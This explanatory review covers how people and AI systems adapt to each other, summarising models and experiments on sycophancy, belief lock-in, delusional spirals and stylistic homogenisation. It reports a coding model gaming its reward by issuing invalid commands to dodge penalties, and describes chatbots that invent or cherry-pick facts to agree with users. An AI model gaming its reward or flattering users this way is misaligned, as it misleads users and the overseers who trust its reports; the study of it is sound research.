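# Mutual adaptation between people and AI systems: do beliefs and outputs converge or drift?

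## How people and AI systems change each other, and how the change is measured

In mutual adaptation, people and AI systems each change in response to the other. People who use a chatbot pick up some of its wording and claims, and they learn which requests get a useful reply. Developers, in turn, adjust the chatbot to what users write and to the answers users prefer. Most of the research concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models learn statistical patterns from a very large body of text and use them to generate new text. A feedback loop forms when a system's outputs change people, and what those people then write or reward changes the system.

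Researchers have not settled where the feedback loop between people and AI systems leads. A chatbot's users might come to hold the same opinions, or each might become more certain of what they already believed. Either outcome could move people closer to the truth or further from it, so researchers need to measure agreement and accuracy separately.

### Two directions of influence

AI systems influence how people speak. Hiromu Yakura, Levin Brinkmann and other researchers analysed 740,000 hours of YouTube talks and other recordings from before and after ChatGPT's release. According to *Role Reversals* in Communications of the ACM, they found that speakers had begun using more of the words and phrases that language models overuse. People also change how they use the systems. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) describes users who learn which phrasings work, find ways round a chatbot's limits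 and settle into routines, with fewer options over time. A user who gets an excellent reply to a routine request may also try a harder one next, and *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) includes this possibility in a mathematical model of such exchanges.

People also shape AI systems, sometimes deliberately, by supplying the text, ratings and choices that developers use to build and correct them. In an experiment at Washington University in St. Louis, participants played the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, both get nothing. According to Communications of the ACM, participants who thought their decisions would help train an AI system rejected unfair offers more often, even though they lost money by doing so, and continued to do so later, when no AI was involved. A developer who treated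 those rejections as a simple record of human preference would misinterpret them, because the prospect of training the system had already changed the participants' behaviour.

### Three speeds of adaptation

The fastest adaptation involves no training. Within a conversation, the model's input includes the exchange so far, so an opinion the user gave early on can influence a later answer even though the model's parameters (the numbers that training sets) stay the same. Stored memory extends this influence to later conversations. Since April 2025, OpenAI's ChatGPT has curated memories in the background from a user's chat history.

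Both mechanisms can encourage sycophancy, a system's tendency to agree with or affirm the user when the evidence does not warrant it. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) links longer context to more agreement and more mirroring of the user's perspective. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) compared three memory systems across five models and found more sycophancy when a model used a memory system than when the same kind of model read the earlier chats. Extracting memories from the chats substantially increased sycophancy.

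Preference training works more slowly. Developers adjust the model's parameters towards the responses that people rate highly or choose, and the change reaches every user, including those who never rated anything. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle of about five hours in which Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, turns users' responses into reward signals, updates its coding model, tests the new version for regressions and releases it. The company reports that users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups after such updates.

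The model also learned to avoid penalties by issuing invalid commands on tasks where it was likely to fail, because Cursor at first discarded any example that contained one. Cursor found the problem and fixed it. A system can thus adapt closely to the record of users' reactions while serving those users worse. OpenAI states that it may use ordinary chats, including memories, to improve its models unless the user turns this off.

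People and AI systems change each other most slowly through published text. People publish writing that AI has shaped, and developers may later collect it to train new models. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran a detection program on a random sample of 10,000 English-language webpages from July 2026. One page in ten showed significant signs of AI authorship, and among pages published after ChatGPT's release the share was over a third. The same program had flagged about 1% of .com pages in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so false alarms probably explain only a small part of the rise. The study did not trace which of these pages developers train on, so it doesn't show how much AI-written text remains after they filter their data.

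The ways an AI system adapts differ in whom they affect as well as in speed. Memory personalises a system's answers to each user, while preference training on pooled ratings and retraining on web text change a system that all users share. Personalised systems are probably more likely to push people apart, and shared systems to pull them together, though neither result is guaranteed.

An older version of the question is whether recommender systems create echo chambers. These systems select which posts, videos or products a user sees, and in an echo chamber people mostly see views they already hold. Hartmann, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research*, examined 129 studies and found no consensus. They attributed this partly to differences in how researchers measured the effect and in which platforms and countries they studied.

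### Convergence, drift and error in a two-person example

Suppose the true answer to some question is 0.7. Ann believes it is 0.2 and Ben believes it is 0.8. Their spread, the distance between the two beliefs, is 0.6. Ann is off by 0.5 and Ben by 0.1, so their average error is 0.3. The table shows what happens to Ann and Ben under three kinds of advice.

| Situation | Ann | Ben | Spread | Average error |
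|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any advice | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| A shared adviser moves both to 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Two agreeable advisers push each further out | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| A shared adviser moves both to 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.4 |

The shared adviser at 0.5 produces convergence, meaning that people's beliefs become more alike. The agreeable advisers produce polarisation, a movement towards opposite extremes. Spread and error both fall in the first case and both rise in the second. With the adviser at 0.3, spread falls to zero but error rises, because Ann and Ben now agree completely and are further from the truth, on average, than when they disagreed.

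As long as the truth lies between the two beliefs, the average error is half the spread, so one measure can stand in for the other. This no longer holds once both beliefs are on the same side of the truth. Agreeing on any value between 0.4 and 1 would lower this pair's average error, but agreeing on a value below 0.4 would raise it. The spread can also grow while the average error falls. If Ann and Ben both started at 0.2, and only Ann read a good study and moved to 0.7, the spread would grow from 0 to 0.5 and the average error would fall from 0.5 to 0.25.

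Averages also hide what happens to each person. The adviser at 0.5 helps Ann but doubles Ben's error, from 0.1 to 0.2. The mean of the two beliefs is 0.5 in each of the first three rows, so a survey that reported only the mean would show no change.

Drift is a steady shift in one person's or one system's beliefs or outputs that no new independent evidence explains. Ann drifts if her belief moves steadily from 0.2 to 0.1 over many conversations in which her adviser only repeats her own view back to her. Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift*, stress that such shifts are gradual and that people often don't notice them. They also count changes in behaviour as drift, such as when a user stops checking a system's claims before passing them on.

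Homogenisation, the counterpart of convergence in a large population, is a loss of variety in people's opinions, ideas or wording. Lock-in goes further, in that a belief becomes dominant and people hold it so confidently that contrary evidence no longer changes their minds. Ann and Ben would be locked in if they stayed at 0.3 despite strong evidence for 0.7. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) simulated people who share one AI adviser and found this kind of outcome. Every run settled on a false value once mutual trust passed a threshold.

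### What the usual measures miss

The standard way to measure a change in belief is to ask people for a rating before and after they use a system, such as how likely a claim is on a scale from 0 to 100. The difference gives the size and direction of the shift but not its cause. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people seek relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. They randomly assigned people to a chatbot that drew on earlier sessions, one that drew on a questionnaire about the user, or one with no personal information. People's views of how competent, useful and close the chatbot seemed over time depended more on repeated exposure than on personalisation. If the researchers had followed only the group whose chatbot drew on earlier sessions, they could easily have mistaken the effects of five days of use for effects of memory. The study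 had no group without a chatbot, so it is unclear how much of the change came from answering the same questions every day.

*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) points out that developers often collect feedback before users have acted on an answer, checked it or experienced its consequences. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, add that some cognitive and emotional changes may not appear in a short interaction. A rating of belief also leaves out how firmly the person holds it, and Lopez-Lopez and colleagues expect fluent, responsive answers to raise confidence without a matching gain in reliability.

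To compare texts, researchers usually turn each one into an embedding, a list of numbers meant to place texts of similar meaning near each other, and compute the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. A value of 1 means that they point in the same direction. In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026), two answers from the same model to the same prompt averaged 0.857, while answers from two different people averaged 0.657. The gap held in all 13 languages studied and under a cruder measure that counts shared four-character strings.

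Comparisons across time are much less reliable. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) re-examined Liu's earlier finding that conservative comments on Reddit began to grow more alike after late 2022. When they cut the same comments to different lengths, average similarity rose from 0.904 at 10 words to 0.968 at 150, an increase eight times as large as the reported effect. When they replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length, 81% of the difference between conservatives and liberals remained. The difference disappeared when they compared only comments of similar length.

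Major news and newcomers can distort similarity scores, as text length can. Similarity jumped in weeks of major political news, when many people discussed the same event, whether or not they agreed about it. Newcomers can also change a forum's average, and people who first posted after December 2022 wrote 73% of the later comments in the conservative forum. Liu and Shu surveyed 31 studies that use such measures. Twelve of these compared periods, and Liu and Shu could not confirm that any of the 12 corrected for length. Randomised experiments are more reliable. In a well-known one by Doshi and Hauser, writers who received an AI-generated idea produced more similar short stories, and the result held under all three embedding programs that Liu and Shu tried. But even a sound similarity score does not show whether answers are true, since two identical answers can both be false.

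Entropy measures how evenly conversations spread over topics. If *p*ᵢ is the share of conversations on topic *i*, the entropy is −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ. Four equally common topics give 2 bits; if one topic takes 97% of the conversations and the other three take 1% each, entropy falls to about 0.24 bits. It doesn't measure what people think about a topic, so two groups that disagree about immigration can have the same entropy as two that agree. Qiu and colleagues treat a loss of diversity as an observable sign of lock-in. This is a reasonable warning, but diversity also falls when people discover the right answer and drop the wrong ones.

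Of these measures, only error against a known answer directly measures accuracy, and most moral and political questions have no known answer. Even when there is one, the score depends on which questions people ask, and those change as people adapt to the system. In an invented example from Li, two models write emails. Both produce a usable draft for 90% of routine requests, but on difficult requests the better model succeeds 70% of the time and the weaker one 30%. The better model's first drafts are so good that most users bring it a difficult request next, while users of the weaker model mostly stay with routine ones. Over the two rounds, the better model scores 81.1% and the weaker one 86.65%. A test on a fixed set of requests would reverse that ranking, so tracking accuracy in a live system requires a record of how the questions changed.

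### How rarely studies observe both directions

Most research avoids these complications by holding one side fixed. One-way studies examine influence in only one direction, either from people to the system or from the system to people. Closed-loop studies examine both directions, which requires a system that changes and repeated measurements of each side.

In *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, Moghaddam and Alipour (2026) reviewed 50 works, of which only 7 involved adaptation on both sides. One of those 7 is a theoretical account of how people and AI evolve together, so at most 6 are experiments. Another 20 works showed adaptation in one direction, with the AI adapting to people in 8 and people adapting to the AI in 12. The remaining 23 used single-shot designs in which nobody adapts. Only 11 of the 50 followed people beyond a single episode.

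The review covers people working on shared tasks with AI systems such as robots, decision aids and chatbots that moderate group discussions. It does not focus on changes of opinion. Moghaddam and Alipour also aimed to cover the range of mechanisms rather than every study, so their counts describe only the studies they selected. Research on beliefs seems to have the same gap, however. Qiu and colleagues complained in 2025 that existing studies concentrated on AI's influence on people and neglected people's influence on AI, and there have been few closed-loop experiments on human judgement so far.

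## Mathematical models of belief under AI feedback

Few experiments observe both how AI systems influence people and how people influence AI systems, so most claims about the feedback loop's long-run effects rest on mathematical models. A modeller can decide who influences whom, run the loop for thousands of steps and change one assumption at a time, but real users may not behave as the model assumes. The modellers below chose their parameters for illustration, or left them unspecified, rather than estimating them from data.

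The models also differ in whether a crowd becomes certain of a false value, settles on a skewed average, or splits into people who are certain of opposite things. These outcomes follow from different assumptions about who hears what, so they aren't competing forecasts for the same situation.

### Lock-in through double counting

In the model of Qiu and colleagues, *N* agents (one AI system and *N* − 1 people) estimate an unknown number μ. At every step, each agent takes a new measurement, which equals μ plus random noise with variance σ². An agent's private belief is the average of its own measurements so far. The belief's precision *p*, which is one divided by its variance, measures how confident the agent should be and grows by 1/σ² at every step.

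Each agent also holds an aggregate belief, with precision *q*, which adds what the agent hears from others. People hear only the AI, the AI hears everyone, and all of them share their aggregate beliefs while keeping the private ones to themselves. The precisions change as follows:

*q*(person, next step) = *p*(person) + λ₂ × *q*(AI)

*q*(AI, next step) = *p*(AI) + λ₁ × (sum of *q* over all people)

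The agent's new aggregate belief is the average of its private belief and the beliefs it heard, each weighted by its term in these sums. A person's trust in the AI is λ₂, and the weight the AI gives to each person is λ₁. An agent with a trust of 1 accepts the other side's stated confidence in full, and an agent with a trust of 0.1 accepts a tenth of it.

This would be the correct way to combine sources if they were independent, but the AI's belief already includes what each person told it earlier. People therefore count their own past opinions a second time, as if someone else had confirmed them. They then report more confidence, the AI incorporates it, and its next answer sounds even more certain.

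The threshold comes from following one unit of the AI's confidence around the loop. Each of the *N* − 1 people adds λ₂ of it to their own, and the AI then adds back λ₁ of that from each of them, so (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ units return after two steps. With 101 agents and trust levels of 0.1 and 0.12, the product is 100 × 0.1 × 0.12 = 1.2. The returned confidence therefore grows by 20% on every round trip, which makes it about 6 times as large after 10 trips and 9,100 times as large after 50. The measurements add confidence only at a constant rate, so the returned confidence eventually outweighs them and the group locks in. If the 0.12 falls to 0.09, the product is 0.9. Each return is then smaller than the last, their total never exceeds ten times the original unit, and the measurements eventually outweigh them.

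The main theorem can't be right as printed, because it concerns the private belief. A private belief averages independent measurements, so it approaches the true value μ however much the agents trust one another. The proof in the appendix defines the error on the aggregate belief, and the result makes sense only for that belief. So people in this model would reach the right answer from their own measurements alone, and they end up wrong because of what they add from the AI.

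"False" here means not exactly equal to μ, so the error can be small. Above the threshold, later measurements count for less (by a factor of 1.2 for every two steps in the example), so the final belief is mostly an average of early measurements. With 100 people, that average still includes many measurements, and the update rules imply a permanent error of only about 2% to 3% of σ, the typical error of a single measurement. The bigger problem is that the error stops shrinking while confidence grows without limit. A large error would require something the model leaves out, such as early measurements that all err in the same direction, or a true value that changes after the group's belief has settled.

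A chatbot with millions of users may still fall short of the threshold because, as Qiu and colleagues warn in a footnote, people tend to trust each voice less as a group grows. A poll of five million people may sway a reader less than a private talk with five friends. If the AI divides a fixed total trust of 1 among its users, so that λ₁ = 1/(*N* − 1), group size cancels out and lock-in requires λ₂ above 1, which means people must trust the AI's belief more than their own. Lock-in therefore depends heavily on whether a system treats a million agreeing users as a million pieces of evidence or as one average. In an extension where people's trust levels differ and drift slowly, lock-in still follows if the products of the two trust levels, summed over all people, stay above 1 by some fixed margin.

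The same researchers also simulated the loop in text, using language models in place of people. GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, simulated 100 agents with opinions taken from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post a view and invite others to change it. One of the four topics was whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the US Supreme Court justice, had failed her own ideals by not stepping down after her second cancer diagnosis. In each round the agents consulted an "authority", simulated by the same model. The prompts described this authority as an expert, but its views came from the agents. GPT-4.1 then placed every agent's opinion on a scale from 0 to 1.

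Variety fell on all four topics, and the group gathered near 0.1 or 0.9. The Ginsburg debate started with two camps and ended in one tight cluster around 0.9 after 200 rounds. The pattern held across eight runs.

This is weaker evidence than it looks. The prompt told agents not to call the matter complex and to take an unambiguous stance, which could push opinions towards the ends of the scale even without a feedback loop. The agents received no new evidence. The topics also have no agreed answer, so the simulation can show that opinions converge but not that they converge on something false. And 100 copies of one model may converge much more easily than 100 people would. Qiu and colleagues also looked for the predicted loss of variety in WildChat, a collection of real chat logs, and found mixed results.

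### A skewed consensus through averaging

Lock-in requires confidence to build up. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) leaves confidence out and still finds that an AI can lead a whole population to a wrong belief. It starts from the DeGroot model, in which people repeatedly replace their opinion with a weighted average of the opinions around them. Each person receives only one noisy signal about the truth, at the start. The best possible estimate is the simple average of all the signals.

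Write *p*ᵢ for person *i*'s belief and *T*ᵢⱼ for the weight that person *i* gives to person *j*. Without AI, each person's next belief is Σ *T*ᵢⱼ *p*ⱼ, summed over everyone they listen to. The AI adds two rules:

*a*(next step) = ρ × *a* + (1 − ρ) × Σ αᵢ *p*ᵢ

*p*ᵢ(next step) = (1 − βᵢ) × Σ *T*ᵢⱼ *p*ⱼ + βᵢ × *a*

Here *a* is the AI's output. The training weights αᵢ add up to 1 and set how much each person's belief counts in the AI's data. The number βᵢ is person *i*'s reliance on the AI. The number ρ lies between 0 and 1, and the lower it is, the faster the AI follows current opinion.

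If everyone can influence everyone else, directly or through others, they all end up with the same belief, but that belief may not match the best estimate. Acemoglu and colleagues call the distance between the two the learning gap.

In an example with two groups, the majority is twice the size of the minority and homophily is 3, meaning that two people from the same group are three times as likely to be in contact as two people from different groups. Majority members then give 6/7 of their attention to their own group and 1/7 to the minority. Minority members give 3/5 to their own group and 2/5 to the majority. The majority's signals average 1 and the minority's average 0, so the best estimate is 2/3. Conversation alone brings everyone to 14/19, or about 0.737, which is 0.070 above the best estimate because segregation gives the majority more influence than its size warrants.

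The table shows the learning gap when everyone relies on an AI with β = 0.3, calculated from the paper's formula for three training weights and three speeds.

| Training weight on the majority | Fast AI (ρ = 0.1) | Medium (ρ = 0.5) | Slow AI (ρ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.136 | 0.152 | 0.201 |
| 2/3, its share of the population | 0.042 | 0.035 | 0.014 |
| 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.048 | 0.119 |

At medium speed, a training weight of 0.9 more than doubles the original gap of 0.070. A weight of 0.5 reduces the gap to 0.048, although the final belief is then too low rather than too high. Weighting each group by its size halves the gap.

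The effect of how quickly the AI updates depends on the weights. The AI's first output is a weighted average of people's original signals, before they have talked to one another. A slow AI keeps repeating something close to that output, while a fast AI follows current opinions, which conversation has already skewed. If the weights match the group sizes, the first output is the best estimate, so slowness helps. If they don't, the slow AI keeps repeating a distorted answer.

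In practice a developer knows neither the exact homophily nor how much each group relies on the system. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore look for training weights that beat having no AI under every level of reliance and across a range of homophily. They prove that a range of such weights exists when the AI updates more slowly than a threshold speed. When it updates faster, such weights form a set of measure zero, at most isolated values that a developer would have to hit exactly. Acemoglu and colleagues liken this to model collapse, the loss of rare content and variety when models are trained on the output of earlier models.

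The theorem is consistent with some fast AIs helping and some slow AIs doing harm. Two of the three fast cases in the table are improvements, and the 0.201 comes from a slow AI that does harm. The proof also assumes a good deal of segregation. For groups in a ratio of 2 to 1, the range of homophily must start above 4 and extend beyond 40, a level at which the two groups hardly speak to each other. The worked case, with a homophily of 3, falls outside this range. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so the result may also hold with less segregation.

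Giving the minority extra weight doesn't reliably fix the problem either. With equal reliance in both groups, a majority weight above 0.8 makes matters worse at any level of segregation in the 2-to-1 case, and the gap widens as segregation grows. A majority weight below 0.5, which favours the minority, helps only at intermediate levels of segregation, at least when people rely on the AI lightly. It overcorrects in a well-mixed population, while in a very divided one the groups have too little contact to limit the AI's tilt.

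The other main result compares one global AI with several local ones. The model now has two topics, and each group has first-hand information about only one. The truth for each topic is set at 1, and the group without first-hand information starts with a belief of 0. A local aggregator learns about one topic from the informed group alone, and that group relies on it more than the other group does. Under these assumptions, local aggregators shrink the learning gap on both topics compared with having none, and replacing them with a single global AI widens the gap on at least one topic.

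With a global AI aggregator, the two gaps always add up to 1, as they do with no aggregator, so it can only move error from one topic to the other. In the two-group example, the gaps without any aggregator are 0.263 and 0.737. If local aggregators update at medium speed, and the informed group's reliance on each is 0.3 and the other group's is 0.1, the gaps fall to 0.147 and 0.472.

That comparison gives the local systems a large advantage, because somebody has already worked out who is informed about what. Uninformed people in it also argue for 0 as though they had evidence, when in real life many would say they don't know. The result supports training on people with first-hand knowledge more than it supports small systems as such.

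### Opposite certainties through agreement

In both of these models, a shared AI brings people's beliefs closer together. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) instead model a single user talking with a chatbot that tends to agree with her. They wanted to explain reported delusional spirals, in which a user grows steadily more confident of a false belief as the conversation continues.

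In their illustration the user wonders whether vaccines are safe, which is true, or dangerous. She starts at 50% and updates by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Each round has four steps:

1. She voices an opinion, drawn at random in line with her current belief. At 60% confidence that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 60% of the time.
2. The bot privately sees two facts. Each points to the truth with probability 3/5 and to the falsehood with probability 2/5.
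3. The bot reports one fact. An impartial reply picks one of the two at random and reports it truthfully. A sycophantic reply gives whatever best supports the opinion she has just voiced, and the bot will make it up if necessary.
4. She updates her belief.

At first the user is naïve and assumes every reply is impartial. A report pointing to danger has probability 3/5 if vaccines are dangerous and 2/5 if they are safe, so it multiplies her odds on danger by (3/5) ÷ (2/5) = 1.5. Starting from 50%, three such reports in a row raise her belief in danger to 60%, then 69%, then 77%. A report pointing the other way divides the odds by 1.5, so only the net number of confirmations matters. Eleven net confirmations raise the odds to about 86 to 1, or 98.9%, and a twelfth raises them to 130 to 1, or 99.2%, past the 99% mark at which Chandra and colleagues call the spiral catastrophic.

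Each confirmation makes her more likely to voice the same opinion again, which makes another confirmation more likely, even though the bot has no plan to convince her of anything. An impartial bot can mislead her only through an unlucky run of true facts, and the chance that misleading facts ever outnumber the others by 12 is (2/3)¹², or about 0.8%. If the bot is always sycophantic, the chance of misleading her is 50%, because the opinion she happens to voice first decides the outcome.

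Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. When one reply in ten was sycophantic, catastrophic spirals were significantly more common than with an impartial bot. A bot that made things up at random, regardless of the user's opinion, also caused some spirals, but significantly fewer. The effect therefore comes partly from false information and partly from matching that information to what the user has just said.

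In example traces where 80% of a bot's replies were sycophantic, its simulated users polarised even though they started with the same beliefs and reasoned in the same way. Some moved quickly towards certainty in the truth and others towards certainty in the falsehood.

Preventing the bot from inventing facts made spirals rarer but did not eliminate them, because the bot could still choose which true fact to report. Each fact has a two-in-five chance of favouring the false view, so if the bot has two to choose from, the chance that at least one favours it is 1 − (3/5)², or 64%. A bot that always tries to please a user already convinced of the falsehood will therefore give her a true fact supporting it that often. In this model, a bot that invents facts tends to push a convinced user further into error once more than one in six of its replies is sycophantic, compared with more than five in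 twelve for a bot restricted to true facts.

Another remedy is to warn people that a bot may be sycophantic. The informed user in the model knows how a sycophantic bot picks its replies but not how often it is sycophantic, so she estimates that rate along with the answer to her question. This made spirals much rarer, but they were still significantly more common than with an impartial bot when 10% to 50% of replies were sycophantic. Spirals became less common from 60% upwards because such heavy flattery is easy to detect. With both remedies combined, spirals were still more common than with an impartial bot when at least 20% of replies were sycophantic. The truthful but selective bot caused more spirals in informed users than the bot that invented facts, probably because selection is harder to detect than fabrication.

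The paper's title makes the result sound bleaker than the model warrants. The naïve user reasons perfectly from the false premise that the bot is impartial, and the very high spiral rates depend on that premise. If an informed user's assumptions about the bot are right, the laws of probability limit her chance of ever reaching 99% confidence in the falsehood to 1 in 99, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she considers possible. A risk that small could still affect many people. Chandra and colleagues quote Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that 0.1% of a billion users is a million people.

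### Conformity and variety in writing style

A model of writing style from July 2026 is useful here because it contains both a shared system and personalised ones. In Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, a style is a set of frequencies for features such as word choices and sentence patterns. Each writer has a preferred style and moves gradually towards a mixture of it and the AI's style. A number *c* between 0 and 1 measures the pressure to conform:

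target style = (1 − *c*) × preferred style + *c* × AI's style

If everyone uses the same AI and faces the same pressure *c* to conform to it, the AI's contribution cancels out when two writers are compared. The difference between them shrinks to (1 − *c*) times the difference between their preferred styles, so at *c* = 0.8 a fifth of it remains. Variety falls but settles at a positive level unless conformity is complete (*c* = 1), in which case it disappears.

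When all writers conform to the AI equally, retraining it on their text leaves them exactly as far apart in style as a fixed AI would. Retraining moves the AI's style to a weighted average of the writers' preferred styles, and writers gather around that point instead of the AI's original style. In simulations where conformity varied between writers, however, the retrained system ended with less variety than the fixed one.

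Personalisation preserves more of the difference between writers. Suppose that a share *s* of each update to a writer's AI comes from that writer's own text and the rest from everyone's. The fraction of the difference that survives is (1 − *c*)/(1 − *sc*). With *c* = 0.8, a fifth of the difference survives when *s* = 0, a third when *s* = 0.5, and all of it when *s* = 1. In simulations with 100 writers, the final diversity score was about three times as high with full personalisation as with none (0.171 against 0.057).

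Thejaswi and colleagues then let writers choose *c*. Conforming makes a text easier to read and may please reviewers, but writers lose some of their own voice and become less distinct. It also makes everyone else less distinct, which writers have no reason to take into account. Suppose the reward for matching the norm is 2, the value of standing out is 1 and the penalty for leaving one's own style is 1. Every writer then chooses *c* = 0.5, although the group would be best off at *c* = 0. If nobody values distinctiveness, the same convergence is harmless standardisation.

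The model is about style and not belief, and Thejaswi and colleagues say plainly that their parameter values are illustrative.

### Why the models reach different outcomes

The models differ mainly in whose opinions shape the answer a person hears. In the models of Qiu and colleagues and Acemoglu and colleagues, everyone's beliefs feed into one output that goes back to everyone, which produces consensus. In the model of Chandra and colleagues, each reply reflects only the opinions of the user who receives it. Users don't influence one another, so small early differences between them can grow until they are certain of opposite things.

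In the style model, personalisation can preserve all of the original difference between two writers but never widen it, so it isn't enough to cause polarisation. Polarisation also requires the user to treat the system's agreement as new evidence. The same mistake drives lock-in. People in both models count repeated beliefs as independent evidence, but in lock-in the system repeats the beliefs of the whole crowd, while in polarisation it repeats the user's own.

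A real chatbot can have both effects at once, since its developers train it on pooled data and it tends to agree with the person it is talking to. None of these four models combines the two, so they can't show which effect would be stronger. The answer might well depend on the topic, since agreement could dominate where users arrive with strong opinions and pooling where they arrive with none.

Evidence from outside the loop weakens both effects. The population in the averaging model receives no evidence after the start. If its members gave even a small fixed weight at every step to fresh, unbiased evidence, their shared belief would move to the truth and then fluctuate around it, whatever the training weights. Lock-in is harder to prevent. The agents in that model already take a new measurement at every step, but above the threshold they still lock in because the echo grows faster than the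 evidence. Less trust would help, and so would an AI that could recognise its own influence in what users tell it. Qiu and colleagues also mention fact-checking and AI abilities that don't derive from human opinion, but leave open how strongly these would counteract the loop.

If a single user is already convinced of the falsehood and her bot confirms it with invented facts in every reply, she would need more than five independent facts from elsewhere per reply before her belief began to move back towards the truth, because two in five of those facts would also mislead her. If the bot can only select among true facts, more than 1.4 per reply is enough. In this model, occasionally checking a claim elsewhere would slow the spiral but not reverse it.

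## Experiments on models that learn from their users

Most of these mathematical models assume that an AI system's answers come to reflect its users' opinions. Researchers can test this by changing what a system receives from people, such as a stored profile, a set of ratings or a body of text, and measuring how its answers change. Almost all of these experiments study only how people influence the system, and not the reverse. The users are either simulated by software or are people who gave their ratings long before the experiment, so nobody reacts to the changed model.

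### What companies may train on

According to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on*, the company trains on conversations from personal ChatGPT plans by default. It does not do so by default for business and education plans or for the API, which other companies' software uses to access the models.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, changed its terms in August 2025. Consumer users had until 28 September to accept or refuse training on their chats, according to MacRumors' *Anthropic Will Now Train Claude on Your Chats* (2025). Tom's Guide's *Your Claude chats are being used to train AI* reported that training is on by default for new accounts.

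Anthropic's *How do you use personal data in model training?* lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as a separate ground for training on a conversation. When a user gives this feedback, Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years, according to *Is my data used for training?*, and can train on it even if the user is a business customer. *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* states that users who later switch training off can't withdraw their chats from models that Anthropic has already trained or begun to train.

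These terms describe what a company is allowed to do, but an outsider can't learn from them what share of chats reaches training, whether a thumbs-up affects the reward, or how much weight it gets relative to a paid rater's judgement. Companies occasionally publish such details, as Cursor did for its five-hour cycle and OpenAI did after withdrawing a GPT-4o update in April 2025. Independent researchers mostly work with public rating data, open models and simulated users instead.

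### Profiles, memory and long conversations

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) measured how user profiles and past conversations affect sycophancy in 14 models from five companies. The researchers generated 3,298 messages from fictional users, each containing a claim that was false, disputed or impossible to verify. A model failed if it went along with a claim it should have corrected or questioned, but not if it agreed with a user who was right.

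Each model answered the same messages with and without extra context. The table shows the average change in the failure rate.

| Context before the user's message | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| One-paragraph profile of the user | +6.97 |
| Profile, then a long conversation that fits the user | +3.53 |
| Profile, then a long technical conversation | +2.42 |
| Long personal conversation, no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
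| Long technical conversation, no profile | −1.45 |

With no context, the models failed on 34.2% of messages from users who signalled that they didn't want disagreement, compared with 16.6% when users signalled medium openness to it and 14.0% when they signalled high openness. These rates average about 22%, so the profile raised failures by roughly a third. A profile of someone else had little effect.

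The profile made all 14 models worse, but the harm depended heavily on the model. Claude 4.6 Opus lost 0.3 points, while GPT-4o Mini lost 21.4. The effect of openness is more worrying for the feedback loop, because the models give the least correction to the people who most resist it.

The messages were designed to invite agreement, so these failure rates don't represent everyday use. Each model also wrote only one reply, so the results don't show how the effect develops over a real conversation.

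*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* used two weeks of real context from 38 people. Memory profiles were again associated with the largest increases in sycophancy, including a reported 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. That figure covers overly affirmative answers in general, so it isn't comparable with the 7 points above. Some models also became more sycophantic after invented context unrelated to the user, whereas technical text slightly reduced failures in the larger study. Context length alone seems to have no consistent effect.

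In both studies, a short profile had a larger effect than a long record. This fits the finding in *Recalling Too Well* that extracting memories from chats increases sycophancy, probably because a summary keeps only the cues that a model can mirror. But the models only mirrored a user's viewpoint more when they could infer it correctly.

*PersistBench* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of stored cue: a strong belief, an identity the user wants affirmed, and a claim to expertise. Its questions are objective and never ask for an answer from the user's point of view. When a model repeats a false belief from the stored profile, it does so without pressure from the user in the current conversation.

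### How a preference for agreement becomes a reward

Users can escape the effects of a profile by deleting it. Preference training changes the model itself, in three steps:

1. People see two answers to the same prompt and choose one.
2. The developer fits a reward model, a program that gives each answer a score *r*, so that the scores reproduce people's choices. In the common Bradley–Terry version, answer A beats answer B with probability 1/(1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B)).
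3. The developer trains the language model towards high-scoring answers. Ideally, each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability × e^(β*r*), where β measures how hard the training pushes.

Suppose that before this training, the model agrees with a user's false belief 20% of the time, and raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one in 60% of comparisons. The reward gap is then ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, and training multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5^β. After training, the model agrees 27% of the time at β = 1, 66% at β = 5 and 94% at β = 10. A mild preference among raters can thus make the model agree almost every time. A model that was more accurate on the subject and initially agreed only 1% of the time would reach 7% at β = 5.

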